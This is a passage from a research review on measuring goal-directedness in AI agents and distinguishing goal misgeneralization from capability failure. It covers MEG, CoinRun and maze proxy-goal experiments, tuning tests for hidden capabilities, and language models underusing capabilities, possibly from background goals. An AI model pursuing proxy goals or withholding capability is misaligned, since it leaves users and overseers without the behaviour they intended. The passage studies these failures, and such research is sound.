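MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, also start from Dennett, but they compare a goal's predictions with random guessing instead of with a set of rules. Their measure is maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. Given a utility function U, they consider every level of expected utility that some policy could reach. For each level, they take the policy that reaches it while being otherwise as random as possible. The resulting set, $\Pi_U^{\rm maxent}$, models pursuers of U at every degree of competence. MEG is the advantage of the best-fitting one over guessing:

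$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi^{\rm maxent}\in\Pi_U^{\rm maxent}}\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{D}\Big(\log\pi^{\rm maxent}(D\mid \mathrm{Pa}_D)-\log\frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\Big)\Big]$$

Here D runs over the system's decisions, $\mathrm{Pa}_D$ is whatever a decision can depend on, and |dom(D)| is the number of options. If the utility function is unknown, one takes the highest score in a class $\mathcal{U}^\Theta$ of candidates:

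$$\mathrm{MEG}_{\mathcal{U}^\Theta}(\pi)=\max_{U\in\mathcal{U}^\Theta}\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)$$

MacDermott and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse that goes left or right in search of cheese, which is equally likely to be on either side. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. Suppose the mouse goes toward the cheese 80% of the time. The best-fitting model gives this a probability of 0.8, so the average log-probability of its predictions is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing at random gives ln ½ = −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. If we don't know what the mouse wants, we need to check only three utility functions over the cheese (wanting it, wanting to avoid it, and not caring), and the answer is again 0.19.

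The same formula can be applied to a mouse that was trained with the cheese always on the right and now always goes right. MacDermott and colleagues do not discuss this example.

| Mouse | MEG toward the cheese | MEG toward being on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Goes toward the cheese 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0 |
| Always goes toward the cheese | 0.69 | 0 |
| Always goes right | 0 | 0.69 |

MEG separates the proxy from the intended goal here only because the cheese's position now varies. In training, the last two mice would behave identically and score 0.69 on both goals. The always-right mouse also gets the maximum score for the goal of being on the right, even if it merely follows the rule "go right". MEG compares the goal only with pure chance, not with that rule, which would also predict the mouse's behavior better than chance.

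The side where the mouse ends up is practically the same thing as its choice. MacDermott and colleagues warn that any deterministic policy can get the maximum score if utility functions can be defined over the system's own actions. They advise measuring goals over other variables, such as states of the environment. The score then depends on choosing the right variables, and a system that pursues something nobody thought to measure may score misleadingly low.

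The experiments on maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) used CliffWorld, a 4 × 10 grid where the agent must get from one top corner to the other without falling off a cliff along the top row. MEG fell toward zero as a good policy was given more random moves. Enlarging the goal from one square to as many as four made it easier to reach, so success was weaker evidence of deliberate optimization and MEG for the actual reward fell. When the utility function was not specified, MEG stayed high because the policies headed for the nearest goal squares and looked strongly directed at those alone. The unknown-utility version can therefore attribute to a policy a narrower goal than the one that produced it.

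The measure can also fail to distinguish means from ends. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can influence an outcome only through certain intermediate variables, it scores at least as high for those variables as for the outcome. A mouse that must be in a certain square to get cheese will therefore score at least as high for reaching the square as for getting the cheese. The measure also gives a goal and its exact opposite the same score, so a mouse that always fled the cheese would score 0.69 for getting it unless one added a sign to the formula.

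MEG may scale better than the agents-and-devices method because one can use a neural network to search for the best-fitting utility function. But it requires running various policies in the environment, and MacDermott and colleagues expect it may be intractable in high-dimensional settings. They too have only small-scale results.

### Asking whether a policy suits many goals

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, do not try to identify the system's goal at all. They ask whether a policy looks like the near-optimal policies that one gets by drawing reward functions at random. They compare three ways of generating a policy: picking one at random from all policies (UPS), drawing random rewards for all states or transitions and solving for a good policy (URS), and doing the same with rewards on only a few of them (USS). Goal-directedness is a ratio of probabilities,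 for example

$$G(\pi_0)=\frac{P(\pi=\pi_0\mid \mathrm{URS})}{P(\pi=\pi_0\mid \mathrm{UPS})}$$

The three-room example has eight policies, so each has a probability of 1/8 under UPS. Suppose each room gets a random reward and the agent cares about the distant future almost as much as the present. The right-hand room is best in a third of cases, and the runner, which always goes right, is then optimal. Its G is therefore (1/3)/(1/8), or about 2.7. The shuttler is never optimal, so its G is 0. These values match the intuition that only the runner looks goal-directed, but the fixed rule "always go right" also describes the runner.

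Xu and Rivera favor simple goals by favoring sparse rewards. A reward on a few states is easier to specify than one on every state, and pursuing it tends to require looking further ahead. Because the probabilities are hard to compute, Xu and Rivera train a classifier to predict how each policy was generated, then convert its estimate into G.

In small random environments with ten states and four actions, Xu and Rivera's classifiers could tell solved policies from random ones. The most useful clue was whether a policy took actions that left it in the same state, which solved policies did less often. The classifiers could not adequately separate policies for sparse rewards from policies for dense ones. In Taxi, a game about picking up and delivering a passenger, a classifier did learn that distinction, but tests on new policies were inconclusive. Xu and Rivera also took trained Taxi policies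 and randomly replaced some of the actions that kept the taxi in place. To their surprise, the classifier trained to tell solved policies from random ones rated the altered policies as more goal-directed than the originals. It may have learned to detect movement instead of the pursuit of a goal.

They also fine-tuned a language model, LLaMA-2-7B, on mathematics problems, using either every token of the text or a few random ones as the training signal. A classifier that used the model's internal activations could tell the two kinds of model apart, even on a different dataset. But a sparse training signal is a property of the training, and concluding that the model itself has a sparse goal requires a further argument.

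G could at most help establish that an agent pursues some goal, not which one. This is the larger problem for goal misgeneralization, since a CoinRun agent that seeks the coin and one that seeks the wall could both score highly.

### Whether goal-directedness can be measured objectively

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that none of these methods measures an objective property. They also criticize attempts to find goals in internal states. Their argument against behavioral measures is mainly about MEG and uses variations on its mouse example.

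If there is no cheese in the grid, every policy is equally good at obtaining it, so MEG gives a score of 0 both to a mouse that searches and to one that wanders. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that this follows from MacDermott and colleagues' proof that a system cannot be goal-directed toward something it cannot affect, but they object that all behaviors are then equally goal-directed toward the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues have a partial answer. They describe MEG as measuring the evidence of goal-directedness that a set of variables provides, and say that a lack of evidence need not mean a lack of goal-directedness. On that reading, 0 is the correct score for an uninformative experiment, and testing whether the mouse is looking for cheese requires a grid that contains some.

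Their objection about coarse goals is harder to answer. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and cream cheese or legal ownership of the cheese might or might not satisfy it. Each possibility adds or changes a condition in the description of the goal, and Rajcic and Søgaard see no general way to tell which description is right. In the CliffWorld result, for example, a policy trained on a broad goal looked as if it had a narrow one. The ambiguity is harmless for some purposes. A researcher can conclude that a CoinRun agent does not pursue the coin without deciding whether its goal is "go right" or "go to the end of the level", but would need to decide in order to predict what the agent will do in a level that continues past the usual end.

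They also consider two mice after the same cheese. If each mouse's choice depends on the other's, the causal diagram contains a loop, which MEG's formalism does not allow. Having the mice move in turn removes the loop, but a strategic problem remains. A mouse that walks away from the cheese may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell, and the other mouse's best move depends on which. Methods from game theory can represent this, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Langosco and colleagues concede that multi-agent systems do not fit naturally into the agents-and-devices framework either. If the second mouse follows a fixed policy, an experimenter could treat it as part of the environment, like the monsters in CoinRun, but this would not work for two systems that adapt to each other.

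Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a goal-directedness score reflects only how well a formal model fits a system. The inventors of these measures would mostly agree. Orseau and colleagues call their result a subjective probability that includes the observer's biases and background knowledge, and McGregor and colleagues consider it a strength that their formalism allows several attributions of goals and beliefs to the same system. Rajcic and Søgaard do not think the measures are fundamentally misguided, and accept that they may have practical value if their assumptions are made prominent.

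This leaves less disagreement than the paper's title suggests. A claim such as "this goal predicts the agent's moves better than these rules do" depends on which rules are listed, but it can still be true or false, and other people can challenge it by proposing a better rule. That challenge is easy to state with the agents-and-devices method, but not with MEG and G, which use random behavior as the baseline.

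The closest thing to a published reply is *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which cites Rajcic and Søgaard's objections and responds by combining behavioral tests with an examination of the model's internal states. In the behavioral tests, a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, had to reach a goal square in grids written out as text. Rotating or mirroring the grids made no significant difference to its performance. However, when the grid contained a key that opened nothing, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were toward it. In another grid, where two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key 67.3% of the time. A measure that listed "reach the goal square" as the only possible goal would rate the two routes equally and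 miss this preference. To detect it, the measure must also include collecting keys as a possible goal.

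## Telling a wrong goal from a lost capability

An agent that runs past the coin may be able to collect it but be pursuing something else, or it may have lost a skill needed to collect it. The two problems need different remedies. Published definitions of "goal misgeneralization" all require the agent to keep its capabilities, but they differ on which ones.

### Able to do something, or able to do the right thing

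Langosco and colleagues attribute a failure to a wrong goal if the agent still acts competently toward something. Their formal definition compares how well goals and fixed rules predict the agent's behavior, and does not depend on whether the agent could have earned the reward.

Shah and colleagues do ask this. On their definition, goal misgeneralization occurs if, in the test setting,

- the model has the capabilities it needs to achieve the intended goal,
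- its behavior is not consistent with the intended goal, and
- its behavior is consistent with some other goal.

Shah and colleagues call the result a capability failure if the model was not capable of pursuing the intended goal. They count a model as capable of a task in some setting if one can quickly tune it to do the task well there, compared with learning the task from scratch. Tuning might mean rewriting a language model's prompt or training the model further on a small amount of data, which is called fine-tuning. They call this definition provisional and hope for a better one.

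One of their experiments shows a clear capability failure. An agent in a simulated 3D world had to visit colored spheres in an order it did not know at the start. In training, it often had a partner bot that visited the spheres in the right order, and it learned to follow the bot. When the experimenters flipped the agent's view vertically, it got stuck near the top of the map. It did not perform any non-trivial task well, and no plausible goal predicts its behavior, so neither definition counts this as goal misgeneralization.

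The same agent steered skillfully around obstacles when its view was the right way up and its partner was an "anti-expert" that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. But it followed the anti-expert and scored far worse than a random policy. Shah and colleagues count this as goal misgeneralization, which by their definition requires the agent to have been capable of finding the right order without a reliable partner. They point out that the agent receives its past rewards as an input, so it could in principle notice that it was visiting the wrong spheres. That doesn't show the agent was able to use this information. It may well have learned to explore by itself, since it sometimes had no partner in training, but Shah and colleagues do not report a tuning test that would confirm this.

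### An agent that cannot recognize the coin

The definitions of goal misgeneralization can conflict over an agent that runs skillfully to the end of a CoinRun level because it cannot recognize a coin anywhere but there. Langosco and colleagues would call this goal misgeneralization. For Shah and colleagues, it depends on how quickly the agent could learn to collect coins elsewhere.

The entries below apply the two definitions to four possible agents. They are deductions, not experimental results.

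| Agent in the test levels | Langosco and colleagues | Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Gets stuck and does nothing coherent | Capability failure | Capability failure |
| Recognizes the coin, runs past it to the end | Goal misgeneralization | Goal misgeneralization |
| Does not recognize the coin, runs to the end, learns to collect coins after brief tuning | Goal misgeneralization | Goal misgeneralization |
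| Does not recognize the coin, runs to the end, needs about as much training as a new network | Goal misgeneralization | Capability failure |

The last two agents might behave identically until someone tunes them. A short experiment could tell them apart:

1. Take the finished agent, which has only ever met coins at the end of the level, and train it further on levels with the coin in random places.
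2. At short intervals, test it on new levels and record how often it gets the coin. The score has to rise well above what an agent gets by bumping into coins, which was more than half of them for the fixed rule that Armstrong and colleagues tested.
3. Train a new network on the same levels and see how much longer it takes to reach the same score.

The comparison with a new network is probably too lenient. The trained agent can already run, jump and dodge monsters, all of which a new network has to learn. So the trained agent would learn faster even if it could not tell a coin from a crate, and it would still count as capable under the definition.

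A more informative comparison would be with an agent trained to reach the end of levels that contain no coins. That agent would have similar running and jumping skills but no experience of coins. If the original agent learned to collect coins much faster, it must have already learned something useful about them. One could also replace the coin with an unfamiliar object and see whether the original agent learns to collect it just as quickly. Neither Langosco and colleagues nor Shah and colleagues report any of these experiments.

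### What the randomized-coin sweep tested

Langosco and colleagues did train a series of CoinRun agents with different shares of randomly placed coins. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly improved how well the agents pursued the coin in the test levels, and larger shares helped more. They counted two kinds of failure:

- **Failure of capability:** the agent dies or gets stuck, so it reaches neither the coin nor the end of the level. They measured this on the training levels, where the coin is usually at the end.
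- **Goal misgeneralization:** the agent misses the coin and reaches the end. They measured this on test levels with randomly placed coins.

The baseline for the second count is a policy that acts as if the coin were invisible and gets it only by accident. Even the agent trained without randomly placed coins stayed below this baseline, so it may not have been entirely blind to coins in unusual places.

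The two counts do not distinguish a wrong goal from the loss of one particular skill. An agent that runs to the end because it cannot recognize the coin adds to the count for goal misgeneralization. The capability count comes from the training levels, so it would miss any skill that the agent loses only when the coin moves.

The sweep also doesn't show whether the original agent could be tuned quickly, because each agent trained on its own mixture of levels from the start. An agent in the 2% condition met randomly placed coins while its network was still learning what to detect. If levels took about equally long, it spent about 4 million of its 200 million training steps in levels with such coins, too many to count as brief tuning. Adding those levels after training might work faster, because the agent can already run and jump, or slower, because it already relies on other features.

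Shah and colleagues instead varied the range of coin positions. Agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to collect them anywhere in the test levels. These agents also had varied coin positions from the start. Both results show that this kind of network can learn to recognize and collect coins in many places, so the task is not simply too hard for it, but they do not establish what the original agent had learned.

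### How quick is quick?

Shah and colleagues call what a system can do after quick tuning "a thorny question", and they settle it only for a toy example. A flight-booking assistant scores each flight on its cost, its number of stops and whether it flies at night, with one weight for each. The user wants cheap, direct, daytime flights, which corresponds to weights of −1, −5 and −3. The user's past choices also fit weights of 1, −5 and 2, so the assistant may learn to prefer expensive night flights.

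Here, quick tuning means changing the three weights. The assistant is capable of choosing the most expensive flight, because weights of 1, 0 and 0 would make it do so. It is not capable of choosing the option with the fewest daytime flights, because it has no feature for counting them. Similarly, the CoinRun agent's network might lack a feature for coins on ledges, or it might have one and give it no weight. We can't tell which just by looking at the network, because it has millions of parameters and its features aren't labeled.

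*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes one way to standardize the amount of tuning. The method updates only a random fraction p of a language model's parameters, usually for 100 steps, and measures the target behavior every 10 steps. Let e be the score for that behavior on data D, and $M_{t,p}$ the model after t steps. Dividing by the score of a model with all its parameters free to change gives

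$$R=\frac{e(M_{t,p},D)}{e(M_{t,1},D)}$$

The experimenters then compare the result with that of control models of similar size that they believe lack the behavior. This lets them judge quickness relative to the controls instead of by an absolute standard, much like comparing the CoinRun agent with one that has never seen a coin. The method still depends on finding controls that actually lack the capability.

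### Does tuning reveal a capability or create it?

If brief tuning works, the agent may have had the capability all along, or the tuning may have taught it. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) takes the first view of language models. It reports that fine-tuning on only 1,000 examples produced strong reasoning, and argues that the most natural explanation is that the ability was already present in the model's weights. It also claims that no amount of later training can bring out a capability that the model did not acquire in pretraining, its initial training on a huge body of text. That seems too strong as a general rule about networks, since pretraining is itself training.

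*Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues that fine-tuning can add capabilities. On one of its measures, scores rose from 29.9 before fine-tuning to 44.6 under one training method, but fell to 28.1 under another. Some gains appeared during training and then faded, so a single test at the end could miss them. However, the model may have had more ability before fine-tuning than its starting score showed, so a higher score later does not prove that fine-tuning created the ability.

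Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, make this point in general terms. Before tuning, a hidden capability and an absent one can produce the same score, and both can improve with more data. They propose measuring how much information a model absorbs from its training examples. For each example, take the number of bits needed to encode the correct label using the model's predictions just before it trains on that example. This is $\ell=-\log_2 p$, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct label. Then subtract the average number of bits that the finished model needs for a new example, and add up the differences:

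$$\mathrm{EDL}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\ell(\theta_{i-1};x_i,y_i)-L_{\rm test}(\theta^*)\big]$$

Here $x_i$ and $y_i$ are an input and its correct label, $\theta_{i-1}$ are the model's parameters before it trains on that example, and $L_{\rm test}(\theta^*)$ is the finished model's average loss on new examples. EDL stands for excess description length.

In a hypothetical example, an experimenter trains two networks on 100 screenshots to say whether the coin is to the left or right of the character. Both start by guessing, with a loss of 1 bit per label, and end with a loss of 0.1 bits per label. One reaches that level after five screenshots, so its EDL is 5 × 0.9, or 4.5 bits. The other guesses for 80 screenshots before improving, so its EDL is 80 × 0.9, or 72 bits. Their final accuracy is the same, but the first network took in far less information, which suggests that it could already detect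 coins.

A low EDL does not prove that the network already had the skill, because a very simple skill takes few bits to teach. It helps to compare the EDL with the number of bits needed to teach the same skill to a network that certainly lacks it. EDL also depends on the training algorithm. Donoway and colleagues define it for labeled examples, but a game-playing agent learns from rewards for its own actions.

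Having a capability may be a matter of degree. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) fine-tuned a language model to match medical terms with their identification codes. Among the facts the model already had some latent knowledge of, it learned those with more latent knowledge faster, mostly by around the fourth to eighth pass through the data. This supports using learning speed as evidence of what a network already knew. It also suggests that a CoinRun agent could be partly able to recognize coins, in which case a yes-or-no verdict would require an arbitrary cutoff.

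If tuning is defined broadly, even the agent with the flipped view is hard to classify. Shah and colleagues count prompt engineering as tuning, and a prompt is an input. If changing the input is allowed, an experimenter could flip the agent's view back, and it would immediately do well. The agent would then count as capable of the intended task even though it does nothing coherent while its view is flipped, so its failure would be neither a capability failure nor a case of goal misgeneralization. The obvious reply is that flipping the view back just removes the distribution shift, but this reply requires a rule for which changes to the input count as tuning and which count as changing the test.

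### A definition that requires optimal pursuit of the wrong goal

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* gives a formal definition that avoids tuning altogether. It treats an agent as a map from each possible distribution shift to a policy, and calls the agent robustly capable if that policy is optimal under every shift. An agent trained on a utility function U misgeneralizes on a set of new distributions if

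1. it is robustly capable with respect to U on the training distributions, and
2. it is robustly capable with respect to some other utility function $\tilde U$ on the new distributions, where its policies are very suboptimal for U.

"Very suboptimal" means that the agent's expected utility is far below the best achievable. If σ is a new distribution, π the agent's policy and π* the best policy for U, then

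$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\sigma}[U]\ll\mathbb{E}^{\pi^*}_{\sigma}[U]$$

The definition requires the agent to remain capable of pursuing $\tilde U$ on the new distributions, but not to be capable of achieving U there. An agent that always took the best route to the end but could not recognize a moved coin would therefore count as misgeneralizing, as it does for Langosco and colleagues.

The optimality requirement is too strict for real agents if taken literally. A CoinRun agent that occasionally falls into lava is not optimal for reaching the end of the level, so an experimenter would have to decide how many deaths to allow.

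The definition is also too permissive, because $\tilde U$ can be any other utility function. The agent with the flipped view is optimal for a utility function that rewards being stuck near the top of the map. Unless the variables in the model rule out such a function, even the clearest capability failure would count as goal misgeneralization. This is the old problem that every policy is optimal for some utility function, and to avoid it the definition needs to restrict which goals count.

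### Estimating capability from subtasks

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, estimate what a model could do without tuning it. They test it on the parts of a task separately, calculate how well it would do on the whole task if it used all those abilities, and compare this with how well it actually does. Their measure of goal-directedness is

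$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{V_{\rm actual}-V_{\rm random}}{V_{\rm capable}-V_{\rm random}}$$

$V_{\rm actual}$ is the model's expected return on the task, $V_{\rm random}$ is the expected return from acting at random, and $V_{\rm capable}$ is the highest expected return that any policy with the model's relevant capabilities could reach. A score of 1 means the model makes full use of its capabilities, and 0 means it does no better than chance. A score above 1 means the experimenters underestimated the model's capabilities.

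The tasks involve stacking three, four or five blocks, each 5 to 10 cm high. In one task, the model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each measurement has noise with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. Everitt and colleagues first ask the model to estimate the height of a single block, and record its errors. They then simulate the tower task 10,000 times, adding errors of that size to the true heights and picking the two blocks that appear tallest. The average result shows what the model could achieve if it measured as carefully as it did in the simpler task.

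As an invented example, take blocks of 9, 8 and 6 cm. The best tower is 17 cm, and choosing two blocks at random gives 15.33 cm on average. If the simulation predicts 16.8 cm for a model but the model averages 16.1, then

$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{16.1-15.33}{16.8-15.33}\approx 0.52$$

A model with poor measuring skills might be expected to reach only 16.1 cm. It would score 1 for the same towers, because it was doing as well as it could.

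In the first of three other tasks, the model had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In the second, it also had to build those towers, with a 20% chance that the environment would replace an action with a random one and a 20% chance of a distracting passage from Wikipedia. The third added noisy measurements to the second. Everitt and colleagues ran each task and subtask 30 times for each number of blocks.

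The tests covered eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, so the results describe models that newer ones have since surpassed. Most of the eight did not make full use of their capabilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but even they seemed to fall somewhat short in the tasks with noisy measurements. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then continued without taking them. Gemini 2.0 Flash performed better when told to "really go for it", but still far below the level predicted from its capabilities.

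The models might simply have become worse at measuring in a longer conversation. Everitt and colleagues tested this with the Gemini models by leading them through the subtasks one at a time in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than when they had to organize the whole task themselves, so length was not the full explanation, although it did seem to hurt Gemini 1.5 Flash. A model might also fail to see how to combine the subtasks. Judging from the logs, the models nearly always saw how, but for three of the tasks the prompt had to include a warning that their first arrangement might not be the best.

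A low score shows that a model has capabilities it is not using toward the goal in its prompt. A diagnosis of goal misgeneralization also requires evidence that the model is pursuing a different goal, which the score does not provide. Everitt and colleagues mention that companies may have trained their models to keep answers short or finish quickly. Such a background goal could explain the missing measurements, but carelessness would also produce a low score.

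A score well below zero would be stronger evidence of a wrong goal. The agent that followed the anti-expert did much worse than a random policy, so its score for visiting the spheres in the right order would be negative on a scale where chance is zero. An agent that had lost its skills would usually score around zero. Doing systematically worse than chance takes some competence, in this case the ability to follow a partner around obstacles. However, an agent with a mistaken map of its surroundings might also reliably head for the wrong place.

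Testing subtasks works best for models that follow instructions. An experimenter could ask Gopher to evaluate 6 + 2 in a new prompt whose examples contain no questions. If it answered correctly, it would be capable of the intended task in Shah and colleagues' sense, because they count rewriting the prompt as tuning. A CoinRun agent takes no instructions, but an experimenter can place it beside a coin on an empty floor. If it walks away, it may not recognize the coin, or it may be heading for the end of the level.

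## Telling a goal from a heuristic by changing the environment

An agent that walks away from a coin beside it may be trying to reach the end of the level, or it may press right regardless of what happens. Capability tests cannot distinguish the two, because both kinds of agent can have all the skills being measured. An experimenter can change what the agent's actions lead to, or what the results are worth, and see whether the actions change too.

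### What a heuristic would fail to do

One can write the rule behind a heuristic as a formula. Let o be what the agent observes, c(o) the cue it responds to (such as "obstacle near") and h the rule. Then

$$\pi(a\mid o)=h\big(a\mid c(o)\big)$$

An agent with a goal picks the action with the best expected result:

$$a^*(o)=\arg\max_a \sum_{s'}\hat T(s'\mid o,a)\,G(s')$$

Here $\hat T$ is the probability the agent assigns to ending up in situation s′ after action a, and G(s′) is how good s′ is for its goal, counting what it can reach from there. If the agent's expectations or the goal's value changes, its choice can change even when the cue stays the same.

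Every network computes its move from its input, so any policy fits the first formula if the "cue" is the entire screen. To rule this out, the definition has to mention what information is available to the agent. An agent follows a heuristic if it keeps responding to the cue in the same way even when it has information that the response no longer produces the old result, or that the result is no longer worth having.

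An agent with a goal should therefore do several things that a heuristic does not explain:

- reach the same end by new means when the usual means stop working
- stop when the end loses its value
- choose consistently between ends, so that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C

### How psychologists test animals

In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, Schulz and Scheuber (2026) draw the same distinction in psychological terms. An animal or person chooses a goal-directed action for its expected outcome, whereas a cue triggers a habitual action regardless of the outcome's current value.

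The standard test is outcome devaluation. *Navigation through the complex world* (Mugan, Amemiya and colleagues, 2023) cites a 1995 experiment by Balleine, Garner and colleagues as a classic case. A rat learns an action that earns food. The experimenters then pair the food with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes the rat ill, and the rat typically loses interest in the food. If the rat was acting to get the food, it should now stop performing the action, but extensively trained animals often continue.

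The test is informative because the illness follows the food and not the action. To stop, the rat has to combine two things it learned separately: that the action brings this food and that this food is bad.

In contingency degradation, the experimenter delivers food just as often when the rat does nothing, so the food is as attractive as before but no longer depends on the action. An action that the rat performs to get food should then fade sooner than a habit. In a related task that Mugan and colleagues describe, rats run up a central track and turn left or right for food. With practice, their paths become nearly identical. When experimenters switch the correct side without a signal, the paths become variable again until the rats learn the new rule.

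An animal can also fail these tests for reasons other than habit. Schulz and Scheuber discuss a study by Gillan and colleagues in which people with obsessive-compulsive disorder kept responding for outcomes they knew were worthless more often than healthy participants did. The patients also knew less about which response earned which outcome, so they may have lacked the knowledge they needed to stop, much as an agent might lack a capability. Long training doesn't always produce habits, either. De Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce them this way in healthy people and failed.

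Devaluation and blocked routes can also give different answers about the same agent. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, compare learning algorithms by what they store. Some store a model of where actions lead and what pays. Others store only a long-run value for each action. In between is the successor representation, which stores how often the agent expects to visit each state $\tilde s$ from its current state s, with later visits counting for less:

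$$M^\pi(s,\tilde s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{1}[s_{t+1}=\tilde s]\;\Big|\;s_0=s\Big],\qquad V^\pi(s)=\sum_{\tilde s}M^\pi(s,\tilde s)\,R(\tilde s)$$

If the reward R changes, the agent can compute the new value immediately by multiplying the old M by the new R. But if someone blocks a route, M itself is out of date.

| What the agent stores | The end loses its value | The usual route is blocked |
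|---|---|---|
| A model of where actions lead and what pays | Adapts quickly | Adapts quickly |
| Expected visits to each state | Adapts quickly | Relearns slowly |
| A long-run value for each action | Relearns slowly | Relearns slowly |

An agent with a successor representation would pass a devaluation test but could fail a blocked-route test. If it failed, whether it counts as having a goal would depend on whether the criteria require passing both tests or only the devaluation test.

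### A devaluation test for a trained network

Schulz and Scheuber propose a devaluation experiment for trained agents, though they have not run it. They would train one copy of the agent briefly and an identical copy for a long time. The experimenter would then make the outcome worthless, either by silently setting its reward to zero in a separate phase or by telling the agent. The agents would get no feedback during the test, so they could not learn from it. Schulz and Scheuber warn that an agent can solve a simple task in many ways, so its behavior alone "constrains little". They would therefore also silence the pathway from cue to response inside the network and test whether this makes the agent sensitive to the outcome's value.

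Testing the CoinRun agents takes more preparation. Their networks have no memory, so the same picture always gives the same probabilities for each move. If an experimenter changed the coin's reward to zero, or to minus a million, after training had ended, the agent would play exactly as before. The rats at the junction could notice that the food was missing, but the agent has no way to find out that the reward has changed, so its unchanged play would not show that it lacks a goal.

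There are a few ways to give a network this information. One could train it to recognize a mark that means "worthless", using other objects, and then put the mark on the coin. An agent with memory could receive its recent rewards as an input, as the sphere-visiting agent of Shah and colleagues did. Or one could resume training on the outcome alone, which is closest to what happened to the rats. An invented version with CoinRun-like levels might go like this:

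1. Train an agent that starts in the middle of each level, with a coin far to the right and an equally valuable gem far to the left, both off the screen.
2. Put the agent in a small room with just a coin, on either side of it, and penalize it for touching the coin until it stays away.
3. Stop the training, return the agent to the full levels, and record whether it now goes left more often.
4. Repeat the procedure with another copy but devalue the gem. If the extra training had merely damaged the agent's skills, the two copies would not shift in opposite directions.

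To shift toward the gem, an agent would have to connect going right with the coin while the coin was out of sight. A standard agent may well fail, because its training never required it to store such a connection separately from its moves. But an agent that reliably fetched coins from anywhere in a level might also fail. A strict devaluation criterion would then classify even the designers' intended behavior as a heuristic, which seems a serious drawback in a test meant to rule out habits.

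The experimenter also has to devalue the outcome the agent is pursuing. If the agent's goal is to reach the right-hand end, making the coin worthless gives it no reason to stop, so it would fail the test just as an agent acting from habit would.

An experiment by Langosco and colleagues shows the difficulty, although they did not design it as a devaluation test. They rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In testing the ratio was reversed, so half the keys were worthless, and the screen showed this. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, so it was evidently not collecting the spare ones in order to open chests. It could have been pursuing keys as an end, which is how Langosco and colleagues describe it, or following a rule such as "approach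 anything that looks like a key". Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the keys displayed in its own inventory in the corner of the screen. The rule predicts this directly, while the goal explains it only if the agent also falsely believed that those keys were in the maze.

### The permeable wall

Langosco and colleagues also tested whether their CoinRun agent was heading for the end wall or just moving right. They replaced the wall with one the agent could pass through. The agent reached it 114 times and went through every time. If those runs are independent, the 95% upper confidence limit on how often it would stop or turn back at the wall is about 2.6%.

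The critic is the part of the agent that estimates future reward. Langosco and colleagues averaged its estimates over 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. When they calculated which pixels influenced the estimate most, the end wall stood out at least as much as the coin. In levels with a permeable wall, the estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall.

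An actor that sought the states its critic valued most would have stayed at the wall or come back to it. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the critic learned the proxy "move to the wall" and the actor learned "move right". The two can differ because the critic only helps to train the actor and does not choose moves, so it is risky to treat the critic's estimates as the agent's desires. Another reason for caution is that a high estimate next to the wall was a good prediction in the training levels, where the coin was always there.

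If reaching a destination means staying there, the result rules out both the wall and the coin's former location as the agent's destination. The agent could still be looking for a coin, finding none in the usual place, and continuing to search further right. The result also does not show that "move right" is a goal, because the rule "press right, and jump when an obstacle is near" predicts all 114 passages equally well. The agent needed no new means to get through the wall, since it only had to keep doing what it had been doing. The experiment compared two possible destinations, so it did not test whether the agent had a destination or was following a heuristic.

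Another of their experiments comes closer to testing for new means. They trained an agent in mazes where a piece of cheese was always in the upper right corner, then placed the cheese at random. The agent ignored it and went to the corner. Every maze had a different layout, so no fixed sequence of moves would have worked, and pressing only up and right would have left the agent stuck in dead ends. "Reach the corner" is therefore a better-supported goal here than "move right" is in CoinRun. But the agent found its new routes with a skill it had already practiced on many layouts in training, and a skeptic could still describe that skill as a large set of learned responses to patterns of walls.

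### Do coherent preferences show a goal?

Consistent choice between ends is easier to test on a frozen network, because the experimenter only has to put two objects in a maze and see which one the agent reaches first. Brown and Young ran this test on their 108 main agents, 12 trained on one object and 96 trained on one object and then another. Four colors and six shapes gave 24 test objects and 276 pairs, and each agent played 100 episodes with each pair. One color and two of the shapes were new to all the agents.

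They call an agent's preferences coherent if each object A can have a score $v_A$ such that

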